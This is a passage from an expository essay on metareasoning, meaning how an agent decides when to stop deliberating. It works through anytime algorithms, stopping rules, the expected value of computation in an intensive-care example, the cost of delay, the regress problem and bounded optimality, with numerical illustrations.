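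$$\tfrac12 e^{-t/2} = 0.08, \qquad t^* = 2\ln(0.5/0.08) \approx 3.7 \text{ minutes}.$$

The plan then has an expected quality of 0.84, or 0.55 after subtracting the penalty for delay. If the penalty were 0.8 per minute, the program should not start at all, because even at first the plan's expected quality would rise by less than 0.8 per minute.

The same formula shows how much a disagreement about the cost of time moves the stopping point. Someone who thinks a minute costs 0.008 would run the program for 8.3 minutes, and someone who thinks it costs 0.0008 would run it for 12.9. Each tenfold reduction in the cost adds 4.6 minutes, whereas the ceiling of $VPI/c$ steps grows tenfold. The size of the shift depends on how fast the profile flattens. If expected quality rose more slowly, as $1 - 1/(1+t)$, costs of 0.08, 0.008 and 0.0008 would give about 2.5, 10 and 34 minutes. If a minute actually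 costs 0.08, running the first program for 8.3 minutes, which is 4.6 minutes too long, leaves a net value of 0.32 instead of 0.55.

### Checking progress and solving backwards

If the running time is fixed in advance, the agent can't adjust it when the program finds a good plan in the first minute or still has a poor one after five. With Hansen and Zilberstein's method, the agent decides when to stop based on what it observes during the run.

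1. The agent observes the quality $q_i$ of its current answer.
2. It looks up the probability $\Pr(q_j \mid q_i, \Delta t)$ of reaching each other quality $q_j$ if the algorithm runs for another interval $\Delta t$. They call a table of these probabilities a dynamic performance profile.
3. It compares the utility of acting now with the expected value of continuing, where that value allows for stopping or continuing again later.

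The third step works backwards, as the dispatcher did with her two checks, from the longest permitted running time, where the agent must act:

$$V(q_i,t) = \max\Big\{\,U(q_i,t),\ \sum_j \Pr(q_j \mid q_i,\Delta t)\,V(q_j,t+\Delta t)\Big\}.$$

The work grows with the number of time steps and with the square of the number of quality levels. With twenty levels and sixty steps, it takes about 24,000 operations. A designer can do this beforehand, so that during the run the agent only looks up whether to stop.

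Suppose the evacuation program has a plan of quality 0.6, and each minute of delay is as bad as losing 0.08 of quality. The next minute of computation has a 50% chance of raising the quality to 0.8, the program's maximum. The chance is 30% after one failed minute and 20% after two, and it keeps falling.

| Failed minutes so far | Chance of reaching 0.8 | Expected gain in quality | Value of acting now | Value of continuing | Decision |
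|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.62 | continue |
| 1 | 30% | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.50 | stop |
| 2 | 20% | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.40 | stop |

The program should run for one minute and then stop, whether or not the plan has improved. In this case the agent gains nothing by checking the plan's quality, because a fixed running time does equally well.

Checking becomes useful if the chance stays at 50% after every failure. The best rule is then to continue until the plan reaches 0.8, which takes two minutes on average and is worth 0.64, against 0.62 for a single minute without a check. But checking may take time too. Half the checks find a failure, after which another minute is worth 0.02, so a check is worth making only if the time it takes reduces the value by less than 0.01. Hansen and Zilberstein's rule subtracts a cost $C$ for every check. At each point, it determines how long to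 run the algorithm before the next decision, and whether to check the quality then or act without checking.

### When the rule is optimal

Hansen and Zilberstein prove that the rule is optimal if the chance of future improvement depends only on the quality of the current answer. The first version is enough if checking is free; otherwise the agent needs the version that subtracts $C$. The example in the table doesn't meet the condition on improvement, because the chance of improvement changes after a failed minute while quality stays at 0.6. Counting the failed minutes as part of the agent's situation fixes this. Hansen and Zilberstein allow the profile to include any features that the agent can observe, but adding features requires a larger table and more data to fill it.

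They also prove that the single-step rule is good enough if evaluating it takes negligible time and if its condition for stopping, once met, stays met. Hay and colleagues give much the same condition. The stopping condition stays met if the gains fall and the cost of time holds steady or rises, as in the table. If the gains rise later in the run, the rule can stop the computation too early, as it does with the dispatcher's two checks.

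In *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*, Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein measured how much this matters. Their test problem was to find a short round trip through 50 to 90 cities. Two of their monitors used profiles from earlier runs, as Hansen and Zilberstein's do. The other two needed no earlier runs because they fitted a curve to the solution qualities seen so far in the current run and extrapolated it. The table gives the average loss of utility, after the cost of time, across the five problem sizes.

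| Source of the prediction | Single-step rule | Looking further ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Profile from earlier runs | 34–57% | 1.8–3.7% |
| The current run | 14–37% | 1.1–1.6% |

The single-step rule did badly because real algorithms often improve little or not at all for a while, and these monitors checked progress about every tenth of a second. A rule that looks only a tenth of a second ahead treats any such stretch as the end of improvement. The researchers chose the cost of time themselves, avoiding values that would have made the problem trivial, so the exact percentages would differ in other settings. But the difference between the columns is too large to be explained entirely by that choice.

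Deciding when to stop is harder when several agents each work on part of a problem and cannot see each other's progress. Carlin and Zilberstein (2010), in *Decentralized Decision Making with Anytime Algorithms*, find that choosing the best joint stopping rule is then NP-complete, even if each agent can check its own progress. A flood committee with one team on rainfall and another on evacuation routes would face this problem unless the teams kept reporting to each other, which also takes time.

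### Thinking while the world moves

So far, the only effect of delay has been a penalty for each minute. In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin, Kolobov and colleagues study agents whose situation changes while they think, such as a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. They treat thinking as one of the agent's possible actions, during which it does nothing else. At every step the agent either thinks or takes the action given by its current plan, and the best choice depends on both the state of the world and the state of its planning.

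They prove that solving this combined problem is at most polynomially harder than solving the original planning problem. This result may be of limited help, because setting up the combined problem may require running the planner to the end, when it is too late to decide whether to stop planning early. The time spent on the combined problem also has to be managed, which raises the question of a regress.

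Their practical method is therefore approximate. It uses a planner that, for each action, keeps an upper limit on the expected cost of reaching the goal and lowers this limit as it works. The planner recommends the action with the lowest limit. The method assumes the next round of planning will lower each limit by no more than the last round did.

For example, suppose the limit for action A is 40 and fell by 2 in the last round, while the limit for B is 44 and fell by 10. In the next round, A's limit might fall by up to 2 and B's by up to 10. In the better of the two versions that Lin and colleagues tested, both fall by the same fraction of their maximum. B's limit then drops below A's if the fraction is above one half. The average gain from another round is 1, counting the gain as zero when A remains the better action. The agent runs another round if this gain exceeds the penalty for doing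 so. This method needs no records of earlier problems, but it relies on the single-step assumption.

Lin and colleagues also define a "metareasoning gap" to measure how much an agent could gain by managing its thinking well. It is the expected cost of following the agent's initial rough plan divided by the expected cost under the best possible policy for thinking and acting. Nobody can compute the second cost in practice, so they replace it with the cost of the best plan when thinking adds no cost, which gives an upper bound on the gap. They tested the method in simulated worlds where an agent crosses a windy grid of 100 by 100 cells, with 1,000 runs for each condition.

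| World | Cost of initial plan | Cost of best plan | Upper bound on gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind, varying cost of thinking | 1,089 | 103.9 | 10.5 | beat every simpler rule |
| Wind, varying cost of acting | 767.3 | 68.1 | 11.3 | beat every simpler rule |
| Very high costs at the starting point | 979 | 113.5 | 8.6 | did well |
| Agent drifts while thinking, mostly away from the goal | 251.4 | 66 | 3.8 | no large gain |
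| The same, with a helpful wind along the top edge | 119.4 | 66 | 1.8 | much better than without the helpful wind |

The simpler rules, such as thinking for a fixed number of rounds at the start or thinking with a fixed probability at each step, did well only when tuned to the particular world. In the first two worlds, the new method beat the best-tuned rule without such tuning.

In the fourth world the best policy was to think for one to three rounds and then move. Under the method, the agent sometimes kept thinking while the wind carried it into unfamiliar cells. It had no record there of how the limits had been falling, so it had to think again and drifted further. A rule that requires more thought in unfamiliar situations is dangerous if the thinking itself leads to those situations.

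Lin and colleagues conclude that their method excels when the gap is large. The last two rows don't fit this well, because the method did much better in the world with the smaller bound. They concede that the gap at the starting point is an imperfect guide, because the helpful wind made the gap larger at many other points. They also tried looking several rounds of thinking ahead and got worse results, because prediction errors built up. Svegliato and colleagues got better results by looking further ahead, perhaps because the quality of a round trip rises along a curve that is easy to extend. How far ahead a stopping rule should look therefore depends on how well the agent can predict its own progress.

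### Can a moral evaluation supply the inputs?

Hansen and Zilberstein's rule needs past runs on similar problems and a measure of how good the current answer is. That measure is hard to get even outside ethics. Hansen and Zilberstein point out that researchers usually score an answer by comparing it with the best possible one, which nobody knows until the problem is solved. For example, when a program looks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, the length of its current route is easy to see, but 250 miles might be the shortest possible route for one set of cities and more than twice the shortest for another.

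One way around this is to use an error bound, a guarantee that the answer is at most some distance from the best. We can sometimes find one for a moral evaluation. Releasing the water from the reservoir floods 30 homes, and no alternative can flood fewer than zero, so the operator can know, without finishing the calculation, that releasing it is at most 30 homes worse than the best option. The bound assumes that flooded homes are the right thing to count and that the release has no further effects.

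Without such a bound, it is unclear whether a moral evaluation is an anytime algorithm. As the operator looked further ahead, the verdict went from release to hold and back to release. Judged by the last row of that table, stopping after the second stage would have given a worse answer than stopping after the first. An ordinary anytime algorithm avoids this by keeping the best answer found so far, but the operator couldn't do that because "hold" looked better at the second stage.

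A service with many similar cases could measure quality by agreement with its own longer deliberation. An ambulance service might take a thousand past calls, have experienced staff work through each one without time pressure, and use their final estimates to calculate how much worse the choice was after one, two or five minutes. This would produce a usable profile, but it would measure how quickly the procedure settles, not whether it settles on the right answer. A procedure that ignored pain might reach its final verdict within seconds and score perfectly. Two services that weighed pain differently would get different profiles, although their stopping times might still be close, which they could check from their records.

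Past runs are harder to find for larger decisions. Svegliato and colleagues note that a profile often requires solving more than a thousand problems to completion, and that these problems may differ from those the system later has to solve. A government deciding whether to build a dam doesn't have a thousand similar dams to learn from, and it can't run even one evaluation to completion if the consequences continue for centuries.

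Predicting from the current run removes the need for past cases, but the government would still have to score its answer at each stage. The fitted curves also assume that progress slows smoothly. Suppose the planners' estimates have barely moved for a month, and then someone points out that the new lake would cover the only road to a hospital. If the planners had followed a curve fitted to that month, they would already have stopped.

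## What does thinking cost when a delay can harm someone?

Every stopping rule needs a figure for the cost of another step. The designer of a game program can choose one by testing several values and seeing which wins the most games, as Hay and colleagues did for Go. A hospital can't rerun an emergency with different values to compare how many patients survive, so it has to estimate how much a delay harms the people who are waiting.

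### The gain from thinking and the loss from waiting

Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, worked on this problem for computer programs that advise intensive-care doctors. They define the expected value of computation (EVC) as the amount by which an agent can expect to be better off after some further computing. If the benefit and the cost can be added on one scale, then

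$$EVC(t) = \Big[\sum_q p(q \mid t)\,u_o(q) - u_o(q_0)\Big] - \big[u_i(t) - u_i(0)\big],$$

where $q_0$ is the agent's present result, $q$ is a result it might have after computing for a further time $t$, $u_o$ is what a result is worth if time is ignored, and $u_i$ is the cost of the computing, including the delay. If the EVC is zero or negative for every $t$, the agent should stop and act.

Russell and Wefald's formula for the value of a computation has the same form. Horvitz and colleagues also cover cases where delay makes one action less effective but doesn't affect the others. For these cases they use time-dependent utilities, in which the value of an outcome depends on when the agent acts, and they represent the harm of delay as a fall in that value.

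### A patient who may need a ventilator

In one example, a 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has difficulty breathing. She is either in respiratory failure (hypothesis $H$) or in only mild respiratory distress. The staff can put her on a mechanical ventilator or leave her off it. If she is in failure and they don't treat her at once, she faces a high risk of cardiac arrest. If she has only mild distress and they ventilate her, they may have trouble getting her off the ventilator, and a long hospital stay would put her at risk of pneumonia.

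The 1989 paper gives no numerical utilities, but Horvitz's doctoral thesis, *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources* (1990), gives some for a nearly identical case.

| | In respiratory failure | Not in failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilate | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Do not ventilate | 0.05 | 1.0 |

On this scale, 1 means the patient's life goes on as if the emergency had never happened, and 0 means immediate, painless death. An outcome has a utility of 0.4 if the patient would be indifferent between it and a gamble with a 40% chance of the outcome rated 1 and a 60% chance of the outcome rated 0.

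Ventilating is better by 0.35 if she is in failure and worse by 0.3 if she isn't. The staff should therefore ventilate if the probability of failure is above $0.3/(0.3+0.35)$, or about 46%.

This threshold rises as time passes. If she is in failure, the value of ventilating her falls until it is no better than doing nothing. Suppose its advantage of 0.35 halves every ten minutes (an invented rate). The threshold is then 63% after ten minutes and 77% after twenty. By this calculation, a patient with a 60% chance of failure should go on the ventilator immediately, but if the staff take ten minutes to decide, she should be left off it, because the delay has made the treatment not worth its risks.

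The program calculates the probability of failure from a belief network, a model of how 37 medical variables affect one another. An exact answer can take too long, so the program splits the calculation into as many as 144 smaller problems and solves the most informative first. After each one, it has a lower and an upper bound on the probability. In a typical run on a computer of the time, the gap between the bounds halved about every 36 seconds. If the program has to act before it finishes, it uses the midpoint of the bounds.

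Suppose the bounds are 20% and 80%. The midpoint is 50%, so the program favours ventilating, which is worth 0.550. Another 36 seconds would halve the gap and put the new midpoint somewhere between 35% and 65%. If every midpoint in that range is equally likely, the program can calculate whether to wait.

| Loss of ventilation's advantage if she is in failure | Expected value after 36 more seconds | EVC | Decision |
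|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.563 | +0.013 | compute |
| halves every ten minutes | 0.559 | +0.009 | compute |
| halves every two minutes | 0.543 | −0.007 | ventilate now |

The harm from delay also depends on which action the program favours. If the bounds were 10% and 70%, the midpoint would be 40%, so the program would favour leaving her off the ventilator. She is already off it while the program computes, so in this model computing further can't do worse than deciding against the ventilator at once. The only cost is running the computer.

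### Stopping early in simulated emergencies

For his thesis, Horvitz built Protos, a program that applies these ideas. In one set of cases, a patient has very low blood pressure, a racing heart and too little oxygen in the blood. The cause is either a loss of fluid or a failing heart. Doctors treat fluid loss by giving fluid and a failing heart partly by removing it, so the wrong treatment can be fatal.

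In the first case, Protos stopped after 9 seconds and recommended fluid, which was worth 0.72. A complete analysis would have taken 865 seconds and led to the same treatment, which by then would have been worth only 0.66. In the second case, the symptoms were different and delay was more harmful. Protos stopped after 89 seconds and again recommended fluid, worth 0.21. If a complete analysis had taken no time, it would have recommended treating the heart, which was worth 0.23 at the outset. In practice, the analysis would have taken so long that fluid would have become the better choice, and it would have been worth only 0.18.

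Horvitz then doubled the rate at which treating the heart lost its value. Protos stopped later, at 113 seconds instead of 89. He attributes this to the threshold, which rose faster with delay and changed when further computing stopped being worthwhile. So more harmful delay doesn't always mean less thinking.

Horvitz says he exaggerated the stakes and the speed of deterioration in these illustrative cases because his networks were too small to test the method on realistic ones, and that doctors usually have more time. He scored each decision with the probabilities the network would have produced if it had finished, so the scores show how well Protos balanced accuracy against delay, assuming the network and the utilities were right. In another case, acting early gained nothing, and all the policies were worth 0.25.

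### What goes into the cost

In a moral decision, each further step of thinking can harm those who wait. Horvitz worked with an intensive-care doctor to measure this harm in micromorts per second. A micromort, a unit used by the decision analyst Ronald Howard, is a one-in-a-million chance of immediate, painless death. If the advantage of putting a patient in respiratory failure on a ventilator halves every ten minutes, the first second of delay harms the patient by about 400 micromorts.

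The harm from a delay doesn't always build up steadily. A delay may be harmless until a deadline, after which the answer is useless, or it may be harmless only at first. The agent may not know when the deadline is. Someone has to estimate all this, and Horvitz acknowledges that doctors seldom know their patients' preferences in detail and make a best guess. For Protos, an emergency physician supplied formulas that calculate the harm from delay using signs such as heart rate and blood pressure.

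Thinking also takes up processor time, electricity and memory that other programs could have used. Horvitz, in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*, adds another drawback, which is that a doctor may not be able to understand the reasons for a machine's recommendation.

Attention spent on one case also delays others, and this can be the largest part of the cost. Suppose the dispatcher with one ambulance and two patients has a list of considerations, each of which takes a minute. The first could change her lead of 10 units with a spread of 20, and each later one has a spread one-fifth smaller. If the lead happens to stay at 10, the single-step rule gives these gains before cost:

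| Consideration | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 20 | 16 | 12.8 | 10.2 | 8.2 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| Gain | 3.96 | 2.59 | 1.59 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

Suppose a minute's wait does each person 0.05 units of harm. On a quiet night the delay affects only the patient who will get the ambulance, so the harm per step of thinking is 0.05 and the dispatcher works through seven considerations. If nine other callers are also waiting for her attention, the harm per step is 0.5 and she stops after four. After an earthquake, with 99 others waiting, it is 5 and she sends the ambulance at once.

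The large change in the stopping point is justified here because anyone can count the callers. But three people who disagree about how bad another minute in pain is could also stop after seven, four and no considerations, and counting callers would not settle their disagreement.

An error in estimating the harm from delay may matter more in one direction than the other. Suppose each step of thinking really loses 0.5 units through delay. A dispatcher who estimates 0.05 goes through three considerations too many. If her lead is still 10 when she starts on them, the three have a combined spread of about 11.7 and together gain about 1.3 units, more than the sum of their separate gains in the table, because several small changes can add up to a switch. But the delay loses 1.5 units, so she ends up about 0.2 units worse off on average. A dispatcher who estimates 5 skips the first four considerations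 and loses nearly 6 units. This pattern won't hold for every decision, because it depends on how much the early considerations are likely to reveal. In the ventilator case with a two-minute half-life, thinking too much is the greater danger.

### Money and harm on one scale

The ventilator calculation didn't need an exchange rate between money and health because the gain from a better choice and the loss from delay both affected the same patient's prospects. The agent needs an exchange rate when it adds the cost of running the computer, or weighs one person's pain against another's risk of death.

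Howard's method converts small risks of death into money at a rate in dollars per micromort. As Horvitz describes it, the rate reflects what a person would pay to avoid a small risk to their own life, or would accept for taking it. For risks below about one in a thousand, the amount rises in proportion to the risk. Above that it rises faster, and beyond some probability no amount of money is enough for the person to accept the risk. The ventilator patient's risks are far above one in a thousand, so the rate doesn't apply to her.

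A rate based on what people would pay for their own safety will tend to be lower for poor people, who have less to spend. In a hospital, one person saves money on computing while another waits. Before the calculation begins, whoever sets the rate makes a moral judgement about how much computing someone else's safety is worth.

A consequentialist might answer that money matters only because of what it can do for people. A hospital that spends less on computing can spend more on nurses, so it could measure the computing bill by the health the same money would produce elsewhere. This makes part of the rate a matter of fact, but the hospital still has to compare benefits to different people, such as pain relief for many against a small reduction in one person's risk of death.

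### Declaring the exchange rate

Another reply is that a designer can publish the rate so that anyone can inspect it. This is better than hiding it, because leaving the rate out doesn't avoid the choice. Horvitz points out that a program without an explicit rule still follows a policy, such as computing until it has a complete solution. That policy treats delay as harmless.

A published rate also lets critics rerun the calculation with their own figures. Horvitz did something similar when he changed one rate in his cost of delay, and the stopping time moved from 89 to 113 seconds. A hospital could publish a range of rates and show which decisions stay the same across it.

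Publishing the rate meets the first requirement for a non-arbitrary stopping point, that the cut-off follow from stated inputs. It does less to meet the second, because a designer can publish a rate without having a reason for choosing it. It doesn't meet the third if people who have inspected the rate still disagree and their stopping points remain far apart. The published rate then shows where they disagree, but someone with the authority to settle the disagreement still has to do so.

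### When harm outweighs the computing bill

In an emergency, the harm from delay may be so large that the price of computing hardly matters. Suppose a computer costs one cent a second to run and a patient's risk of death rises by 10 micromorts a second. One person values avoiding a micromort at \$1 and another at \$100. Including the price of computing, each second of delay is equivalent to 10.01 micromorts for the first person and 10.0001 for the other. Although their valuations differ a hundredfold, they will stop computing at practically the same moment.

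The reply fails for slower decisions. Suppose the hospital is deciding which of two patients to operate on first, and delay adds 0.0001 micromorts a second, or about nine a day. The first person now counts each second as 0.0101 micromorts and the second person counts it as 0.0002, a fiftyfold difference. The first would stop much sooner, because the computer bill now makes up most of the first person's total.

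Even in an emergency, the reply only takes money out of the dispute. If one of the dispatcher's patients is in severe pain and the other is in slight danger of dying, she still has to compare the two harms. To estimate the harm of thinking longer, she also has to know how fast each patient is getting worse, and she may not know this until she has already done some of that thinking.

### Buying time with a holding action

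The agent may be able to take a reversible action that reduces the harm while it thinks. Such a holding action postpones the decision, which Horvitz defines as an irrevocable allocation of resources. In his thesis, he suggests that an advisory system could recommend a preliminary action within minutes and review it as the calculation continues, but he doesn't test this.

Suppose the ambulance takes the same route to both of the dispatcher's patients for the first four minutes. She can send it at once and choose between them when it reaches the fork. On a quiet night, this gives her time to weigh four considerations without delaying help to either patient. A fifth would still be worth a minute's wait at the fork, because its gain of 0.44 is more than the 0.05 lost by waiting.

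With nine other callers waiting, the holding action changes little. Her thinking no longer harms the patient who will get the ambulance, but it still harms the others, so the harm per minute falls only from 0.5 to 0.45. She stops after four considerations, as she would have without the holding action. Holding actions work best when most of the harm from delay would fall on the people they protect.

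A holding action can also do harm. When the ventilator's advantage halves every two minutes, the program should ventilate at once. Suppose a breathing mask would slow the decline to a halving every ten minutes. Another 36 seconds of computing would then be worth 0.009, before counting any harm from the mask. The staff should use the mask to gain that time only if its harm is less than 0.009, equivalent to a 0.9% risk of death. If the mask doesn't slow the decline, they lose 0.007 by waiting, plus whatever harm the mask does.

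A hold that looks reversible to the agent may not be reversible for the person subject to it. A benefits office might suspend a payment while it checks a claim, reasoning that it can pay the full amount later, but the claimant may lose their home in the meantime. The upper limit on how many steps the office should deliberate is the value of perfect information divided by the harm from the delay each step causes. If the office underestimates that harm by a factor of ten, the limit becomes ten times too high, and the claimant may wait far longer than a correct calculation would allow.

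## Does deciding how long to think lead to an endless regress?

The benefits office can't work out how long to deliberate until it has estimated the harm of each day's delay, and the claimant waits while it makes that estimate. Every method described so far has this difficulty. Working out the value of a computation is itself a computation that takes time, so it seems that the agent should first decide whether it is worth doing. That decision takes another calculation, which the agent would also have to justify, and so on without end.

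### A calculation about calculations

Suppose the dispatcher again has a lead of 10 and each step of thinking loses 0.5 units through delay, but she doesn't know whether the spread for the evening traffic is 5 or 10. After subtracting that loss, considering the traffic would lose 0.46 units if the spread is 5 and gain 0.33 if it is 10. If the two are equally likely, it loses on average, so she should send the ambulance without considering the traffic. If she first looked up the spread in the service's records, she could consider the traffic only when the spread is 10, which would gain 0.165 units on average. The look-up is worth making if it loses less than that through delay. But she may not know how much it would lose, and finding out would take more time.

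In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, the economist Barton Lipman (1991) objects that it is inconsistent to suppose that an agent chooses its actions imperfectly, because choosing better takes time and effort, yet chooses its decision procedures perfectly. Simply assuming how such agents behave is ad hoc. If a theorist instead derives their behaviour from some kind of optimising, either the limits on their rationality disappear or the regress begins.

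Conlisk (1996) argues in *Why Bounded Rationality?* that deliberating about an economic decision is costly and that good economics has to consider all costs. This principle is hard to reject, but it implies that economics also has to consider the cost of working out how much to deliberate, then the cost of working that out, and so on. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, counts this regress among the paradoxes that any theory of limited agents must solve.

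Some writers have drawn a stronger conclusion. Mongin, in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, questions whether optimising is enough to make an agent rational, which even most theorists of bounded rationality accept. He considers three topics, the last of which is the regress, and concludes that the first two support only a weaker claim, so the case against optimising depends on the regress. He had already written about the regress with Walliser in *Infinite Regressions in the Optimizing Theory of Decision* (1988). Lipman, who discovered that work after completing his own, notes that its approach and conclusions are quite different.

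The regress matters for the search for a non-arbitrary stopping point. If an agent uses a calculation to decide when to stop thinking, but has no reason for stopping its checks on such calculations at the second level, it has only moved the arbitrary choice up a level.

One practical reply is that the amounts at stake often shrink from one level to the next. Suppose the look-up is equally likely to cost the dispatcher 0.1 or 0.2 units. It is worth making on average, so knowing the true cost would help only when that cost is 0.2, by sparing her a look-up that costs 0.035 more than it gains. That knowledge is therefore worth 0.0175 units, about a tenth of what the look-up gains before its cost. If thinking costs 0.5 units a minute, that would justify about two seconds of thought.

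The stakes don't always shrink, though. A government planning how to evaluate a dam may be choosing between a month's review and a five-year study, and that choice could matter as much as the decision about the dam itself. An agent also can't prove that the stakes are shrinking without doing the calculations it hoped to avoid, so it has to rely on experience. In 1987, Horvitz wanted a theoretically sound way to set the extent of metareasoning, but expected that designers would often have to impose limits found by experiment or simply assumed.

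### A model in which the regress stops

Lipman illustrates the problem with an agent that can take either \$100 or a prize worth \$200 if a given 500-digit number isn't prime and nothing if it is. Like Savage's bettor, the agent has all the information it needs but doesn't know what it implies. Lipman represents this ignorance by letting the agent treat logically impossible states of the world as possible, and represents computation as the process of ruling them out.

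Whether the agent should test the number first depends on how likely it thinks the number is to be prime. If it thinks prime and not prime are equally likely, the second prize is worth \$100 on average, and testing first would raise its expected winnings to \$150. If it knows that only about one in 1,150 numbers of that size is prime, it should take the second prize without testing, because a test would add only about nine cents to its expected winnings.

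An uncertain agent has more than two options. It can test the number, approximate the answer, buy a book of algorithms or learn a programming language. It may be uncertain about how well each of these would work, and then it has further options for reducing that uncertainty. Lipman asks whether this expansion ever ends. Let $U(O)$ be the agent's uncertainty about a set of options $O$, and let $D$ give the options available for dealing with a given uncertainty. The expansion ends at a set for which

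$$O = D(U(O)),$$

because every way of thinking further about the options in the set is already in the set. Mathematicians call this a fixed point.

Lipman proves that a fixed point exists. Adding one level after another may not reach it, even after infinitely many levels. In that case, the theorist combines the options from all those levels into a new starting set and continues adding levels. Lipman shows that this process always reaches a fixed point if continued long enough.

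The theorist climbs these levels to write down a complete model of the agent's situation, but the agent doesn't have to. The theorist then assumes that the agent takes the option it perceives as best. Lipman sees no alternative to this assumption. If an agent sees one option as best and takes another, the only explanation he can find is whim, and nobody can hope to predict behaviour that rests purely on whim.

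The theorem answers the charge of inconsistency by showing that a limited agent can coherently use the procedure it judges best. But it gives the dispatcher little guidance, because Lipman allows that an agent's perceptions may be "highly imperfect, even totally inaccurate". If she is convinced that thinking about traffic is a waste of time, ignoring it is optimal in the model, even on nights when the spread is 20 and considering the traffic would bring a net gain of 3.46 units.

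### Dividing time between choosing a method and using it

An engineer can try to stop the regress by measuring how long one level of reasoning takes and treating that time as fixed. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, study how an agent should divide its time between planning how to solve a problem and solving it. Planning leaves less time for the solution, but good planning can make the solution much faster. They include the time taken by the top-level analysis, which works out this division, as a constant.

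Suppose a program that plans evacuations takes 12 minutes with its usual method. If it first spends $m$ minutes looking for a better one, the run takes $2 + 10e^{-m/2}$ minutes. The total is shortest when one more minute of looking saves exactly one minute of running:

$$5e^{-m/2} = 1, \qquad m = 2\ln 5 \approx 3.2 \text{ minutes}.$$

The run then takes 4 minutes, so the total is 7.2 minutes instead of 12. If the top-level analysis takes one minute, the total is 8.2. That minute doesn't change the best division, because the analysis takes the same time whatever it recommends. It only affects whether to do the analysis at all, and the analysis saves time as long as it takes less than 4.8 minutes. The designer can time it beforehand.

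This example also avoids the dispute over how much harm delay does. A minute of looking and a minute of running do the same harm to the people waiting, so two planners whose estimates of that harm differ tenfold would still divide the time in the same way. They would no longer agree if the program could stop early with a worse plan, because they would then have to weigh the plan's quality against the harm of delay.

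Breese and Horvitz (1990), in *Ideal Reformulation of Belief Networks*, tested the approach on a real computation. A program can solve a belief network faster if it first groups the variables into good clusters, but finding them takes time. Their program chose between searching for better clusters and solving the network with the best ones found so far. They found that the benefit of controlling the search this way depended on how the value of an answer fell with delay.

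The constant in the model stops the regress only if the top-level analysis takes about the same time in every case. Someone also has to decide whether to use the analysis at all. A designer can make that decision once for thousands of cases, and the main answer to the regress starts from this fact.

### Choosing a program instead of a deliberation

Horvitz introduced the term "bounded optimality" in 1987 for getting the most value from computation, given the problems the designer expects and the limits on the agent's resources. He suggested judging an agent over a period of time. For each kind of problem, the agent's score is the value of its best immediate response plus whatever its best way of computing adds, minus any loss from the computing itself. The designer weights these scores by how often each kind of problem arises.

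He doubted that the idea was well defined in every setting, because the best way to control reasoning might depend on what the agent would conclude at some arbitrarily high level of metareasoning. Checking that a strategy is the best in the middle of a decision could also take so long that the result loses its value, so he thought designers would have to do most of the checking in advance.

Russell and Subramanian give the idea a precise definition. An architecture $M$ is a machine, and $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of all programs it can run. A program's value $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ is the utility of the history it would produce in each environment in the set $\mathbf{E}$, averaged using the probability of each environment. The bounded-optimal program is

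$$l_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}).$$

Good's type II rationality requires the best deliberation in each decision, whereas bounded optimality scores whole programs by the results of their actions. If a program reasons about its own reasoning, at one level or several, its score already reflects the time this takes. The best program is the one with the highest score, whether it does no metareasoning or two levels of it.

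Some program always satisfies the definition, because a machine with a fixed memory can hold only finitely many programs. Russell and Subramanian consider a chess program on a computer with eight megabytes of memory. There are $2^{2^{26}}$ ways to fill that memory, a number with about twenty million digits. Under tournament rules, at least one of the resulting programs has the best expected score, though Russell and Subramanian don't claim to know which.

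The agent faces no regress because it just runs its program. The designer still has to search for a good program and decide when to stop looking, but can usually do this before any urgent decision arises. The designer can also spread the effort over every decision the agent later makes, though this second advantage disappears if the agent will face only one.

### Three procedures and an unknown deadline

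Russell and Subramanian work out the best program for a simple class of agents. Each agent has a set of decision procedures, each with a running time and a quality, which is the expected reward for following its recommendation. When the agent must act, it follows the recommendation of the highest-quality procedure it has finished.

If the agent knows its deadline, the best program runs only the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If each second of delay lowers the value of the result by a fixed amount $c$, the best program runs only the procedure with the highest quality minus $c$ times its running time. Running a weaker procedure first would only use up time, since the agent would ignore its recommendation.

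Suppose three procedures run for 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce results of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. With a six-second deadline, the agent should run the second. If instead each second of running subtracts a fixed penalty from the quality, the agent should run the third procedure when the penalty is below 0.1 and none when it is above 0.1, because every procedure adds 0.1 in quality per second. Two designers who set the penalty at 0.01 and 0.09 will therefore build the same agent, while two who set it at 0.09 and 0.11 will build one agent that thinks for seven seconds and one that doesn't think at all.

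Russell and Subramanian also suppose that the deadline is unknown and equally likely to come at any moment in the first ten seconds. When a signal announces the deadline, the agent acts on whatever answer it has. If the agent runs all three procedures in order, they finish after 2, 7 and 14 seconds. The deadline has a 50% chance of falling between 2 and 7 seconds, when the agent has an answer worth 0.2, and a 30% chance of falling later, when the agent has an answer worth 0.5. The program's expected value is $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.25$.

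| Program | Procedures finish after | Value |
|---|---|---|
| First procedure alone | 2 s | 0.16 |
| Second alone | 5 s | 0.25 |
| Third alone | 7 s | 0.21 |
| First, then second | 2 s, 7 s | 0.25 |
| All three in order | 2 s, 7 s, 14 s | 0.25 |

The sequence does better than the highest-quality procedure alone, but no better than the second procedure alone. Running the first procedure first gives an early answer, which gains 0.1, but delays the second by two seconds, which loses 0.1. If the first procedure took only one second, running it before the second would be worth 0.30, while no single procedure would be worth more than 0.25.

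Sequences can also do better in more realistic cases. Russell and Subramanian simulated a machine that reads postcodes on letters and must finish with each letter before the next arrives. It could use any of 40 neural networks, which took from 1 to 40 units of time to run, and the slower networks were more accurate. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence performed about 7% better than the best single network, with no extra computing power. Its advantage grew as the arrival times became less regular.

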